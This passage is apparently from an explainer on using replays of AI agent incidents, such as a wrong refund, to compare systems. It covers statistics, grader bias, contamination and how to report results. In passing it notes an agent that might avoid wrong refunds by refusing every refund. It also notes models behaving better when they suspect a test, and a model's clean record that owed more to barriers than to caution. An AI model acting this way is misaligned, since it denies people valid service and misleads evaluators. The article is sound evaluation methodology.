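*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for benchmarks. It separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second. The paper also describes two sets of questions on which models averaged about 83%. On one set, models were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. Similarly, an agent with a 10% error rate in a replay might pick the wrong order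 10% of the time in every case, or every time in one case out of ten, and a shop could fix the second problem much more easily.

If the shop has only one incident, it can vary the details by using other pairs of similar order numbers, changing the products and prices, listing the orders in a different sequence, and rewording the complaint. AISI did this on a larger scale with its 100 scenarios. The formatting is also worth varying. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, cites an experiment in which small changes to a prompt's format moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an old model, by up to 76 percentage points. The survey recommends reporting when reasonable changes of this kind reverse a ranking.

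Variations also help find the cause. If the error disappears when the two order numbers look different, the similar digits probably caused it. But all the variations come from one incident, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred separate incidents.

### Three claims

Someone who sees a difference between two systems in a replay might conclude that the substitute would have acted differently in this incident, that it is less prone to this kind of failure, or that it is safer overall. Each conclusion is broader than the last and needs more evidence.

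The claim that the substitute would have acted differently is about one event. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) explains why this matters after a crash. Investigators want to know what would have happened in that particular drive if the car had braked earlier, and a realistic video of a similar drive doesn't tell them. For the refund log, testing the claim requires the exact prefix, the order database as it was at the time, and a branch point where the agent still had a choice.

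Agents behave partly at random, so a difference between two systems has to be stated as a probability. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of how well models diagnose agents' failures, estimates probabilities by changing one of the agent's actions, repeating the rest of the run several times, and recording how often the agent completes the task correctly.

Suppose the old agent refunds the wrong order in 10% of reruns and the new one in 5%. Either agent would probably avoid the mistake in a fresh attempt, so the shop should report the drop from 10% to 5%, not just that the new agent would probably have avoided the incident. A single good decision can also mislead. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack once but rarely did so in reruns.

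To claim that the substitute is less prone to this kind of failure, the shop first has to define the kind. It could be refunding the wrong one of two orders with similar numbers, or it could be making any mistaken refund. One incident represents the first, narrower set of cases much better than the second. The shop then needs incidents from several systems, variations on each incident, and an uncertainty interval that accounts for repeated runs of the same incident.

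The cases must also belong to the population the replay is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of prompts whose creators had labeled them violations of AI companies' rules. Of the ten about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A high "failure" rate on those prompts is therefore weak evidence about safety. For the same reason, a reviewer should confirm that the recorded action in each incident was wrong given what the agent knew at the time.

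Whether the substitute is safer overall depends on how often each dangerous situation arises, how bad each failure is, and what else the system gets wrong. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate in real use, unless there is reason to think the test resembles real use. In two well-known sets of harmful prompts, the prompts resembled each other much more than they resembled real user queries, with similarity scores of about 0.18 and 0.06. That comparison used ordinary queries, so the prompts may still resemble what attackers write.

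Incident replays can help support this last claim, but they aren't enough on their own. A shop would also need replays of its ordinary traffic, tests for other kinds of harm, and ideally a monitored trial in which the new agent handles a small share of real customers.

### What else can distort the comparison?

A grader who knows that the original agent canceled the wrong shipment may judge a similar hesitation by the substitute too harshly, or excuse it because nothing went wrong this time. Suggestions can also sway model graders. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges checked whether an agent had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had received a false "expert" warning that the run was faulty, and it marked the run as a failure. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how earlier scores, including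 some the researchers assigned at random, influence AI judges.

The most reliable fix is to remove judgment from the grading. The shop can decide before any runs that a refund call on order 4471 counts as a failure, and a simple program can then check the order number. Where that isn't possible, graders shouldn't know which system produced a run or how the original incident ended. The shop can also mix in ordinary cases so that graders don't expect a failure every time. Using several judges helps too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variation in results on one safety benchmark to the choice of judge. Since judges can err more often on one system than another, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judges' accuracy separately for each system.

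If an incident was made public, a newer model may have trained on the transcript and on articles explaining what the agent should have done. Comparing training dates is a first check, but companies don't always publish them, and an incident can spread in forms that are hard to trace.

The best protection is to keep some incidents secret. In July 2026, NIST announced an evaluation program that uses datasets developers can't access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Incidents are harder to keep secret when testing a commercial model, because the test has to pass through the vendor's servers. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes the ARC benchmark's "semi-private" data, which runs on outside servers under arrangements to stop developers from logging or reading it. An incident is therefore most useful as a secret test the first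 time anyone runs it. If the secret incidents are about as hard for the original system as the published ones, a substitute that does much better on the published incidents than on the secret ones has probably seen the published ones before.

After an incident, a vendor might add an instruction to check order numbers carefully, or train the model on the published log. The vendor should fix the fault, but replaying the log then tests the fix rather than the agent's general care. Suppose the updated agent makes no errors in 300 runs of the original log, but makes 27 errors in 300 runs with other similar-looking numbers. The patch hardly helps beyond the published case, and customers should expect the 9% error rate. For the same reason, engineers tested the repaired TCAS software on millions of encounters, not just the one at Überlingen.

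**A substitute system can avoid the recorded harm but cause a different one.** For example, an agent can avoid all wrong refunds by refusing every refund. Suppose again that one chat in 5,000 involves two confusing order numbers, and that the new agent cuts the error rate in those chats from 10% to 1%. In a million chats, wrong refunds of this kind fall from 20 to 2. But if the new agent also turns down one more valid refund in every 10,000 chats, it makes 100 new errors. A replay that counts only wrong refunds would show a tenfold improvement and miss the new errors.

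So the shop should score everything that happens in a run, including unfinished tasks, and use ordinary chats to look for errors that the incident wouldn't reveal. It also has to decide how serious each error is. A refused refund may be easier to correct than a canceled shipment, but a hundred refused refunds might still cost more than 18 wrong refunds.

A system may have a clean record because it was unable to misbehave, not because it held back. GPT-5.5's reasoning suggests that its clean record in AISI's scenarios owed more to practical barriers than to caution. But Järviniemi and colleagues warn that there is no clear way to verify the reasons a model states, so reading its reasoning isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

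A better check is to make the harmful action legitimate. The shop could set up a case in which the customer really does want order 4471 refunded. If the substitute can't complete that refund either, perhaps because it keeps sending the call in the wrong format, its clean record on the incident isn't evidence of good judgment. For a security incident, the equivalent is to put the same attack within the permitted scope of a sandboxed exercise.

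The replay must also be able to produce the failure. Kaur recommends running the test on a *positive control*, a system known to have the fault, to measure how often the test detects it. The baseline rerun can serve as this control, so if the original agent never repeats its mistake, a clean result for the substitute is weak evidence. A replay that makes every system fail is no more useful, because it can't separate a careful agent from a careless one. If a model behaves better because it suspects a test, its clean record is weaker evidence than even a good positive control would suggest.

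### What a replay should report

Most published safety results leave out the figures needed to judge them. Kaur looked at nine documents from leading AI companies and found only one harm rate with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials. Anthropic's document for Claude 2, an early model, reported 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts. But the company sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful. A replay similarly involves multiple runs of each incident, so its results should include counts for both incidents and runs.

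A log may also be too incomplete to replay. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes checking six preconditions before a replay, although its first version doesn't check whether the surroundings can be recreated. The following list combines Kaur's template with the requirements specific to replays and uses the refund case as an example.

| What to report | Example for the refund replay |
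|---|---|
| The exact claim | The new agent is less likely to refund the wrong one of two orders with similar numbers |
| Both systems | Model versions, harnesses, instructions, tools, settings, safety filters and dates of the runs |
| Where the incidents came from | Six from the old agent and six from a trial of the new one, how the shop searched for them, and any it left out |
| Ordinary cases and near misses | 200 random refund chats and four wrong refunds that a filter blocked |
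| The handover | Branch point after the order lookup, with every change to the prefix |
| The surroundings | A restored order database and a simulated customer, and which results a model invented |
| The definition of failure | A refund call on an order the customer didn't complain about, fixed before the first run |
| Failures and runs | Exact counts for each incident and each system, including the baseline rerun, with any excluded runs and the reason |
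| Uncertainty | An interval for the difference that allows for repeated runs of the same incident |
| Grading | Who or what graded the runs, what they knew, and their error rate for each system |
| Other outcomes | Valid refunds refused, tasks left unfinished and any new kinds of harm |
| Ability | How often each agent completes the same refund when it is the right one |
| Earlier exposure | Which incidents were public, since when, and whether either vendor had patched them |
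| Awareness | How often each agent voiced suspicion of a test or of invented results |
| Who ran the test | Who paid for it, and any ties to either vendor |
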